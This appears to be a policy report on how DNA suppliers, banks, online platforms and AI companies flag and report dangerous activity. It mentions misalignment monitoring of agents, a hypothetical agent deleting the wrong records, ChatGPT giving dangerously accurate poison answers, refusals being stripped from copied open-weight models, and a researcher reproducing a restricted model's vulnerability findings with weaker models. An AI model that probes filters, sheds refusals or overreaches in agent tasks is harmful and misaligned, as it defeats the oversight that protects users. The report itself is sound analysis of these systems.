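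The companies could have noticed a problem in either the sequence or the customer, but nearly all of them missed both. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test shipped fragments. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The test covered one kind of order at one time, so it can't give a general failure rate. EBRC planned a broader test for 2024 and 2025, with different types of customers and sequences.

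None of the companies had broken the law, because no US law regulated DNA synthesis. Esvelt told the senators that the industry consortium had asked Congress for regulation. Its members did not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised buyers, but no authority could tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate. He proposed an independent board to decide which laboratories may have which sequences.

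Screening software also goes out of date. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the Microsoft-led study whose sensitive data a non-profit now releases by tier. In that study, existing screening software failed to detect thousands of AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The researchers and the software's makers then updated the tools. The updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

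Some of the proteins in the remaining 3 per cent may be harmless, because the designs were computer predictions and nobody knows how well they would work. The update restored much of the protection, but the companies will probably need to repeat it as design tools improve.

Most screening of DNA synthesis orders is still voluntary. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) said in June that standards vary between companies and that no universal rule requires them to screen every order to the same level. By late November the US government had a new screening policy for federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says Congress has not yet passed a requirement that covers other buyers. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, in a draft Biotech Act.

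Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusually broad support, from both parties and from the industry, for an American law requiring screening. She suggests that if foreign companies had to screen to sell in the United States, many would start screening without a treaty. A law would also protect companies that screen from being undercut by those that don't. As DNA gets cheaper to make, screening accounts for more of its cost.

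### Reports of suspicious payments

Banks have much less choice. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require American banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Criminals know this figure and can stay below it, so since 1996 banks have also had to file suspicious activity reports. A bank must generally file one when it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to *Anti-Money Laundering*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The authorities deliberately left the word "suspicious" vague so that neither criminals nor banks could rely on a simple rule.

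Suspicious activity reports go to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which lets police and other agencies search them. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

FinCEN does not say what share of suspicious activity reports investigators use. The best indication comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by their lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept records of follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to one. If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. To comply with the anti-money-laundering rules, the banks employed more than 14,000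 people and spent about $2.4 billion.

The banks' figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. They seem to use the reports much more as records to search than as reasons to open a case. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, opened 11.7 per cent of their cases in 2025 because of a report under the Bank Secrecy Act, usually a suspicious activity report. But in 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened, at least one report concerned the main suspect. The FBI linked 38.8 per cent of its active investigations into complex financial crime to suspicious activity or cash reports.

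Law enforcement agencies show less interest in the routine reports on cash transactions. According to GAO, they used FinCEN's search portal to look at only about 5.4 per cent of those filed from 2014 to 2023.

Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that the system doesn't justify its cost or the loss of privacy. He thinks investigators who have already noticed a crime could get a warrant for the records. His 275 is an estimate for the IRS alone, since FinCEN gives no comparable figure for the FBI. A warrant is also less useful to investigators who don't yet know which bank a suspect uses. But his distinction between noticed and unnoticed crimes is a good one, because a system that mainly supports existing investigations does little to reveal the unnoticed ones.

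### Why banks report too much

A bank can face a heavy fine for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent customer. Riggs Bank was fined $25 million for failing to file reports. If filing a report costs a bank $50 in staff time, it makes financial sense to report any transaction with more than a one-in-500,000 chance of leading to a fine of that size.

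*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) develops this into an economic model. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so investigators have to rely largely on whether the bank filed one. As fines rise, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious. If it reports every transaction, its reports give investigators no more guidance than if it had reported none.

Takáts found that American data fitted the model, since banks filed more reports as fines rose, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. One false report concerned Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks pay something for distracting investigators.

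Many reports also lack useful information. *SAR quality over quantity*, written by a lawyer and published by Adams & Reese, describes reports that banks filed because of a cash threshold or unusual but lawful behaviour. These reports often left out facts that investigators needed and did not explain how the activity might be connected to a crime.

Pressure on banks does not always have this effect. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not. After an inspection, banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities had reprimanded them or taken other action. Both high-quality and poor reports increased in number.

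Italian inspectors can ask a bank why it failed to report a particular transaction. This may teach its staff what to look for, which a large fine alone would not do. Gara and colleagues also cite a comparison of the Netherlands and the United States after both gave banks more discretion over what to report. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where regulators relied on educating banks, but only more numerous in the United States, where regulators relied on harsh penalties.

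### Child abuse reports from online platforms

US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but doesn't require them to search for it. Platforms send the reports to the CyberTipline, which the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC staff try to work out where the offender and the victim are, then pass the report to the police there.

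For the Stanford Internet Observatory report *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people from platforms, NCMEC, the police and other groups about this system. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, and one detective could be responsible for 2,000 reports a year. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest in the United States range from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

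The researchers concluded that the main problem was that police could not tell which reports mattered most, rather than the number of reports. Two reports might look almost identical, each describing one person uploading one image, even though one would produce nothing useful and the other would lead police to someone who was abusing a child. One officer said that many big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

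Better reports would have helped. NCMEC considered only 49 per cent of the reports from 2022 actionable. The rest lacked necessary information or contained widely shared images that many people had already reported. Some platforms left important fields empty or did not tick the box for a suspected meme, an image that people share as a joke or in outrage. Police then spent time on reports that were unlikely to lead to a prosecution.

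Another box on the form records whether anyone at the platform has viewed the file. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that police need a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the platform has viewed. Platforms often left the box blank even when an employee had viewed the file, so police had to apply for a warrant before they could judge how urgent the case was.

NCMEC could not freely tell platforms how to do better. Another appeals court had treated it as part of the government, and the US constitution restricts government searches without a warrant. If NCMEC told a platform what to look for, a court might decide that the platform had searched on the government's behalf and throw out the evidence. New platforms therefore had to learn from more experienced ones. An employee of one platform told the researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think", and asked them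 whether that was right.

Officers also wanted to know what the platforms suspected. One officer often received reports about accounts that hackers seemed to have taken over, but felt obliged to investigate the original owners because the platform had not stated its suspicion. Some platforms did not share their suspicions because they feared that a wrong guess could ruin a prosecution. Grossman and colleagues prefer the practice of a platform that gives a detailed assessment and repeatedly tells the police to verify it.

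Platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time an officer asked for more. Congress extended the requirement to a year in 2024.

In 2025, Amazon sent the CyberTipline 1,098,047 reports of possible child sexual abuse material after scanning billions of items from the public web to clean its AI training data. Amazon's *CSAM transparency report 2025* says that employees later reviewed the reports and found that 99.6 per cent were false positives. Amazon retracted all but the 4,376 real ones.

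Amazon's filter wrongly flagged fewer than one item in a thousand, but about 250 of its reports were wrong for every one that was right. Employees would have removed almost all of these errors if they had reviewed the images before Amazon reported them. Amazon submitted about 5 per cent of the CyberTipline's 21.3 million reports that year. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* states that Amazon's reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims.

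The reports also misled the public. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, explains that companies ticked the form's "Generative AI" box for different reasons. The hundreds of thousands of Amazon reports with this box ticked could easily be mistaken for evidence of hundreds of thousands of AI-generated images.

### What made alerts useful

FinCEN's Rapid Response Program handles far fewer cases than the main reporting system and has clearer results. It quickly shares information with its counterparts in other countries to help victims of online fraud recover money that has gone abroad. In fiscal year 2025 it made 392 referrals. Victims had reported losses of $362.6 million to the programme, and its partners froze half of this and returned $95.5 million.

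The programme begins with a high base rate, because most people who report a theft have actually lost money. Each referral also concerns particular payments and goes to an agency that can get them frozen. The three larger systems have some of these advantages but not all:

| | DNA companies | Banks | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert | Usually the company's own staff | FinCEN | NCMEC, which passes it to the police |
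| Must the supplier report? | No general duty in the United States | Yes | Yes, once it is aware of the material |
| Who must act on it | The company, if it has chosen to screen | Nobody in particular | The police, as far as time allows |
| Coverage | Uneven | About 335,000 registered institutions and other filers | Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025 |

A body designated to receive reports can compare those from different companies and tell each company what its reports lack. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) warns companies whose reports consistently lack substance, and publishes the names of those whose reports mostly fail to show where the offence occurred. Its 2025 list included Amazon's AI services, Grindr and xAI, and it saw significant improvements from all three in early 2026. A DNA company that doubts a customer has no comparable body to ask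 whether the project is legitimate.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* lists the details that make a report worth investigating. Police need to know when the incident happened, where the offender and victim are, and which internet address the file was uploaded from. They also need the file or conversation itself. With enough detail, NCMEC can pick out the most urgent cases. In 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400.

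Even a detailed alert achieves little if nobody has to respond. According to BuzzFeed News, which investigated a large leak of suspicious-payment reports, banks may process a payment they have reported and earn money from it. Its sources said that nobody reads most of the reports. A duty to act also requires enough people to carry it out. One person told the Stanford researchers that a platform can detect and report an image in milliseconds, while an investigation takes months.

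Coverage matters because offenders can choose the supplier that checks least. In 2023 Facebook sent the CyberTipline 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267, although many of Apple's products also store users' files. The difference probably reflects how hard each company looked more than how much abuse material its users shared. Banks can partly make up for what other banks miss, because more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to exchange information about suspected money laundering and terrorism. In the DNA test, two companies did not ship, but this made little difference because 36 others did.

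## How AI companies flag sensitive requests and alert developers

American law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material, but no similar law requires AI companies to report requests for an exploit or for help with a dangerous virus. Each company decides whom to tell. It usually tells the customer who sent the request or the developer whose application passed it on, and much less often the police.

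### From a high score to a cut-off

Since it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI has scored for risk the requests that developers' software sends to its models. If a developer's requests keep scoring high, usually for seven days, after a warning email, OpenAI cuts the developer off. For example, if the developer sells hospitals scheduling software that sends staff's questions to an OpenAI model, every hospital that uses the software loses that feature.

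OpenAI may start with a milder step. Chat programs normally display an answer as the model writes it, but when OpenAI suspects that a user is breaking its rules, it may hold back the whole answer while it runs further checks. The user sees the answer only if it passes, and later than usual. ChatGPT and Codex users can run into similar checks, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

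The consequences depend on the subject. In cybersecurity, OpenAI applies extra monitoring to the API models it rates High or Critical for cyber ability. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, requests fail with an error labelled "cyber_policy". The customer loses access for seven days, but can ask support to restore it sooner if they think the block is a mistake. In biology and chemistry, a user loses access permanently if OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, and the company says it cannot currently unblock an individual.

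### One abuser among 10,000 users

A developer can attach a safety identifier to each request so that OpenAI can block one user instead of all of them. OpenAI advises developers to create the identifier by hashing the user's email address or account number, which produces the same code every time without revealing the original. For visitors who have not logged in, the developer can send a code for the session.

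Suppose the scheduling software has 10,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, and OpenAI's filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. That produces about 200 false flags a day. One night someone uses a nurse's account to send 40 requests for exploits, and the filter flags them all.

| | Without identifiers | With identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI sees | One customer with 240 flags instead of the usual 200 | One code with at least 40 flags, and only about two others with more than one |
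| What the software company learns | Someone among its 10,000 users may be causing trouble | Which account is responsible |
| Who loses access if it continues | All 10,000 users | One user |

Without user identifiers, OpenAI could mistake the extra 40 flags for the result of a busy day. If it does notice them, the software company has to search its own records, if it keeps any, for the user responsible. It has about a week to do so before the 9,999 innocent users also lose the service.

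When requests include identifiers, OpenAI can send the software company's support staff or investigators a notice about the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, a technical reference for developers, each notice contains the identifier, the time, a label of "warning" or "deactivation", and a reason, which may be blank. It has no field for the request itself. The software company can look up the identifier, find the nurse and ask whether someone has stolen her password, which OpenAI can't do because it has only the identifier.

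A user whom OpenAI has blocked over biology will have trouble regaining access, even after proving their innocence. Giving them a new identifier would conflict with OpenAI's request that developers stop blocked users from opening new accounts. For cybersecurity, OpenAI says it uses human review and warnings before blocking an individual user, which should prevent some mistaken blocks.

OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. A developer with many customers has a good reason to use them, since they protect the innocent ones. Others may not bother until they get into trouble. In an older thread on OpenAI's forum, *API Policy Violation Warning*, contributors advised a developer who had received a warning to tag requests with user numbers. Identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so even a careful developer who sends them with text requests can forget to send them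 with image and voice requests.

New accounts are harder to deal with, since anyone can get another email address, and with it a new code, in a few minutes. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests that developers make users log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. This is easy for software that hospitals buy for their own staff, but a free public chatbot would lose many honest users if it asked for a passport.

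### When the provider keeps no records

A hospital may insist on zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store the hospital's requests or the model's answers. OpenAI still limits access when suspicious cyber activity passes its thresholds, so it presumably keeps some count of flags. But its staff can't compare today's requests with last week's. They might know that an account had triggered 40 flags in one night, but not that each request was aimed at a different hospital.

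OpenAI compensates for zero data retention by acting on single requests. It may return an error to customers with this setting as soon as its filter classes a request as potentially suspicious, sometimes partway through the answer. Customers who choose more privacy may therefore have more of their legitimate security work interrupted and have less evidence to contest the interruptions.

### Refusal codes

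Anthropic gives developers a short explanation with each answer that its filters stop. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a response that the API marks as a refusal, with the category "cyber" and the sentence "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The scheduling company's software can read the category and then show the nurse a suitable message, record the refusal against her account or hand the request to a weaker model.

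Developers can easily overlook these refusals because they arrive as successful responses. A developer who watches only for errors will think everything is working, and in a batch of requests, a refused one counts as a success. When the model itself declines, without a filter stepping in, its answer is ordinary text with no code marking it as a refusal. After a filter refuses a request, the developer has to remove the flagged text or start a new conversation before continuing.

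Like Anthropic's code, OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error names the subject, but neither identifies the words that caused the problem. An important difference is that Anthropic's code applies to one answer, while OpenAI's warnings apply to a customer or user over time. A developer could build a similar warning system from Anthropic's codes by counting each user's refusals. Anthropic recommends tracking refusals, but mainly to help developers find faults in their own prompts.

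### Alerts about an AI agent's own conduct

OpenAI also has a newer type of alert, based on what the model does rather than what the user asks for. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Suppose the hospital asks an agent to delete last year's appointments and it starts deleting next year's. Nobody has made a dangerous request, so a filter designed to detect malicious users would have nothing to flag.

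OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions. It looks for signs that the agent has misunderstood its instructions while opening or moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. It can also stop the conversation. A flag means someone should check the work, but it does not establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed.

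An organisation can have these alerts sent to a webhook, an address on its own server that receives automatic messages. Each message contains only a reference number, which the organisation's software uses to fetch the type of concern, the model, the time and the codes it needs to find the request in its own records. OpenAI reviews the agent's work while the agent carries on, so the appointments may be gone before the alert arrives, and stopping the conversation does not restore them.

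The two types of alert cover different channels:

| Channel | Alerts about a user's requests | Alerts about an agent's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI can stop the agent automatically only if it can link the steps of a conversation |
| Chat Completions API, an older interface | Yes | No |
| Images and Realtime (voice) APIs | Yes | Not listed as covered |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, to the account holder | Yes |

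The monitoring applies to OpenAI's Astra models, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*. To receive all the alerts, an organisation must set up one webhook for each API project and another for staff who sign in through ChatGPT. When someone uses ChatGPT on a computer, OpenAI can often pause the chat, explain its concern and let the user continue. On mobile phones, and for customers with zero data retention, it may end the chat without a detailed explanation or any way to resume.

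### Warnings that are hard to act on

In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a software developer describes asking Codex to build a tool that would let logged-in users and administrators export account records from the developer's own system. Codex wrote the code, and about a day later the developer received a warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI upheld the warning without saying which prompt had triggered it, which rule applied or what to avoid next time.

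This is only the developer's version of events. Exporting account records is ordinary work, but someone stealing customer data might need very similar code, so the flag is not absurd. But the developer learned nothing from it, and a person who builds log-in pages, backups and account tools all week can't stop doing all of them. OpenAI replied on the forum that clearer information would be useful and that it had no timeline to share.

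Other notices have been just as brief. An earlier one, which OpenAI quotes on a help page, mentioned only "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". People who receive an account warning can appeal through a link in the email. OpenAI asks them to describe the relevant activity and explain why the warning was a mistake, which is difficult if they don't know which activity caused it. The process works better when a particular request fails, because the user can send support the exact message, the time and the request number.

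OpenAI has some reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would help attackers probe the filter. Anthropic had the same concern when it hid some of Fable 5's safeguards. Explanations can also be wrong, because a filter may react to a pattern that nobody has described, and a developer given a confident but mistaken reason could fix the wrong thing.

These arguments apply mostly to fine detail, such as the score or the phrase that raised it. Naming the flagged conversation and the relevant section of the rules would reveal much less, since an attacker already knows what they asked for. It would also help an honest developer a lot, particularly when the warning arrives a day and several hundred requests after the conversation that triggered it. OpenAI could also give fuller explanations to customers it has already vetted, who have less reason to probe the filter and more to lose if they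 do.

### From suspension to the police

OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in June 2025 for possible violent activity, and the company banned the account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the police. Canadian police say that in February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life.

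Some employees had urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report recounted in Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*. The leaders decided against it, citing a lack of evidence of an imminent threat, according to *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. This was consistent with the company's policy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes an earlier company statement that reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others.

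The ban may have achieved little. *The Warning That Was Ignored*, an article on an education website, says the shooter opened a new account and kept using ChatGPT. Nobody can know whether calling the police eight months earlier would have prevented the attack, since officers might have found nothing they could act on. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

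OpenAI treated a group of biology cases in much the same way, according to another *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised in Pearl (2026), *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. In summer 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, mostly poisons. Experts who later read the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the *Journal* that it refers such queries to the police when it considers them a credible real-world danger.

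In some of these cases the model had already answered, so a ban came too late to keep the information from the user. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, and that OpenAI still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that could block health researchers. The false blocks on Fable 5 later showed that this concern was reasonable, but refusing less often makes what happens after an answer more important.

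OpenAI's silence is easier to defend here than in the Canadian case. Many of the hundreds of people were probably curious, writing a novel or testing what the model would say. Reporting them all would have repeated the over-reporting that burdens police and bank investigators, and exposed innocent people to questioning. Pearl also points out that chatbots have so far mostly given wrongdoers general advice and encouragement, some of which they could have found in a book.

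A test of imminent danger suits a shooting better than a biological attack. Someone who wants to grow a pathogen might need months of laboratory work, and for most of that time the threat would not look imminent. Banning the person early also stops the provider from seeing what they do next. A provider could pass a small number of serious but slow-moving cases to biosecurity specialists, who could decide whether the police needed to know. No American law requires it to. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, makes this point about five cases that Anthropic stopped voluntarily and published in September 2026. In these cases, scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons.

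### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out how the company handles threats of violence. After an automated system flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context and looks at the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, have the user banned or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It now describes this test as flexible, because a person planning an attack may never tell a chatbot the target, the weapon and the date. When OpenAI bans someone, it also tries to find their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones.

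Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with a linked account if it closes their teenager's account over violence. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on hurting another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to an arrest. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those numbers. Without an earlier figure, it is unclear whether the new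 policy has made OpenAI much more willing to refer users to the police or ChatGPT simply has more users.

In one case, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and police arrested the man. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the charges and complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators couldn't tell whether the model had discouraged him, played along with a story or suggested the idea.

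OpenAI reports far more often where it has a legal duty and a designated recipient. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to NCMEC about child safety in the first half of 2026. The two figures measure different problems, and an abusive image is much easier to recognise than a real threat. Still, when a company is not obliged to make referrals, they depend on its own judgement.

### Requests that no single provider sees

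Even a provider with excellent alerts sees only its own traffic. Suppose each company investigates any user who triggers 20 flags in a day. A user who splits 40 dangerous requests evenly among four companies that day would trigger at most ten flags at each, too few for any of them to investigate. AI providers have no equivalent of NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, to compare different companies' reports about people who ask for exploits or pathogens.

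An open-weight model running on someone's own computer produces no alerts, because its maker never sees the requests. Pearl describes how a company can train a cheaper model on a leading model's answers and release it for anyone to download. Others can then remove its refusals. He guesses that the abilities that alarmed the US government in 2026 might be about two years from appearing in an uncensored model.

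### Warning governments about what models can do

Governments can't see who is using a downloaded model, but they can find out what it can do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for warning governments about a model's dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone had misused them. The system is loosely based on how researchers report software flaws.

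Suppose a tester discovers, before a model's release, that the model can break into the control systems of power stations. The tester reports this to a coordinator, an office that sorts such reports and alerts the agencies and companies that can respond. The developer can restrict the model, and the government can arrange for power companies to use it first to find and repair their own weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues also describe an improvement to an open-source tool for biological design. Officials couldn't withdraw the tool, but an early report would give them more time to develop countermeasures.

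Companies may be reluctant to report because they worry about leaking trade secrets or attracting regulators. Vague definitions could make matters worse by causing either too much reporting or too little. A company that fears punishment for failing to report will report everything, as platforms do with the CyberTipline, while one that doubts its legal protection will report nothing. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed experts, many of whom independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague.

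*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version for Congress, puts the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. The office would have 15 staff and a first annual budget of $8 million to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, most of them from five to ten companies. That is at most 67 reports per employee, far fewer than a detective may receive from the CyberTipline. A separate working group would deal with each type of threat. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, for instance, might lead the group on nuclear weapons. Dividing the work this way would give somebody a clear duty to act on each report, which is not the case for most reports of suspicious payments.

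The proposal relied partly on an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the Commerce Department their safety test results. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress does not appear to have created the coordinating office. As a fallback, Kraprayoon and colleagues had suggested that companies report voluntarily, perhaps to an independent research organisation.

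Anthropic's Project Glasswing was close to the power-station example, except that Anthropic chose the defenders itself. A government coordinator could have passed the warning to hospitals and water companies that were not on Anthropic's list and compared it with what other developers were finding.

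## How long a restricted capability stays out of reach

An early warning about a dangerous model is useful only until attackers can get the same results without it. They may find the same software flaw themselves, or someone may publish an open-weight model about as good as the restricted one. Researchers have measured how long each takes.

### Finding the same flaw twice

Governments sometimes keep a software flaw secret so that their spies can use it. The risk to everyone else depends on how often other people independently find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. If rediscovery is common, criminals may soon be using a flaw that the government could have had fixed. Two studies published in 2017 gave very different estimates of how common it is.

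The research institute RAND obtained data on 207 software flaws and their exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. RAND treated the group as a stand-in for a government agency. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* reports that in a typical year outsiders found and published 5.7 per cent of the flaws the group was holding. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter became public within about 18 months and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

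In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used software makers' records to count how often at least two parties had separately reported the same serious flaw. Their first version, in July, put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent a year, according to the security news site Naked Security. They revised the paper in October, after learning that some apparent duplicates in the records for Google's Chrome browser came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice.

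| Software | Flaws studied | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. OpenSSL's best-known flaw, Heartbleed, went unnoticed for about three years before two teams found it within days of each other, but the project's records credit only one of them.

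The two studies' results differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's group wanted flaws that would stay useful, many of them in closed products such as Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied open source programs that many people search for flaws, often for a reward. Herr's sample was also much larger, and his team notes that RAND had accurate dates for only about 127 of its flaws.

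Neither study directly measures how often a hostile government or a criminal gang finds a flaw and keeps quiet about it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this objection to the RAND figures, which count only flaws that became public. The data from Herr and colleagues have a similar problem, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out. Herr and colleagues think their rates are probably underestimates. Brown, of Exodus, which has supplied a secret flaw to a law enforcement customer, doubted that flaws last as long as RAND found. He told Motherboard that the average lifespan was closer to one year, with a maximum of three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

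### From yearly rates to half-lives

If outsiders find a constant share r of the remaining secret flaws each year, the share still secret after t years is (1 − r)^t. Half of the flaws are no longer secret after ln ½ ÷ ln(1 − r) years, which is the half-life. The last column of the table assumes that people search ten times as hard and are therefore ten times as likely to find a flaw at any given moment.

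| Yearly rate | Basis | Half-life | Half-life with ten times the searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND | 11.8 years | 14 months |
| 10.8% | Chrome | 6.1 years | 7 months |
| 20% | Top of the withdrawn July estimate | 3.1 years | 4 months |
| 21.9% | Android | 2.8 years | 3 months |

These half-lives are only rough guides, because the rate isn't constant. For 13.9 per cent of the Android flaws, a second report arrived within a month, whereas a constant rate of 21.9 per cent a year would mean only 2 per cent by then. After six months there were hardly any more second reports. This is partly because reports stop when a fix appears, and partly because researchers tend to search where others have just found something.

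RAND's own figures don't fit a constant rate either. At 5.7 per cent a year, the average life would be 17 years, but Ablon's estimate is 6.9 years, which corresponds to a half-life of less than five years. One likely reason is that 5.7 per cent is the median of many yearly results, so a few years in which many flaws became public would barely affect it.

Both studies long predate AI models that can search for flaws well, and recent events suggest their rates are now too low. In the PHP2Shell case, two teams reported the same underlying flaw on the same day, and a third company's staff later found it in one night. Aspen Digital, part of the American policy organisation the Aspen Institute, describes how the researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model with weaker Claude models that anyone could buy. He connected these models to a harness, software that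 gives a model tools and memory and guides it through a long task.

AI may also make discoveries less independent, since people who give similar models similar prompts are likely to find the same flaws. A flaw's age is no longer a strong reason to think it will stay hidden, as Mythos Preview showed by finding an old one in OpenBSD. But software makers can run the same searches, and if they find a flaw first, they can fix it before anyone exploits it.

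### How far open-weight models trail

Restricting a model that can find and exploit flaws is different from keeping one flaw secret, because the model keeps finding new ones. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how soon such abilities reach models that anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

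The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest needed an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

The second test, called The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network and must find its own way through. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

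| Open-weight model | Similar closed model on short tasks | Lag | Similar closed model on the long attack | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months. It had previously measured six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

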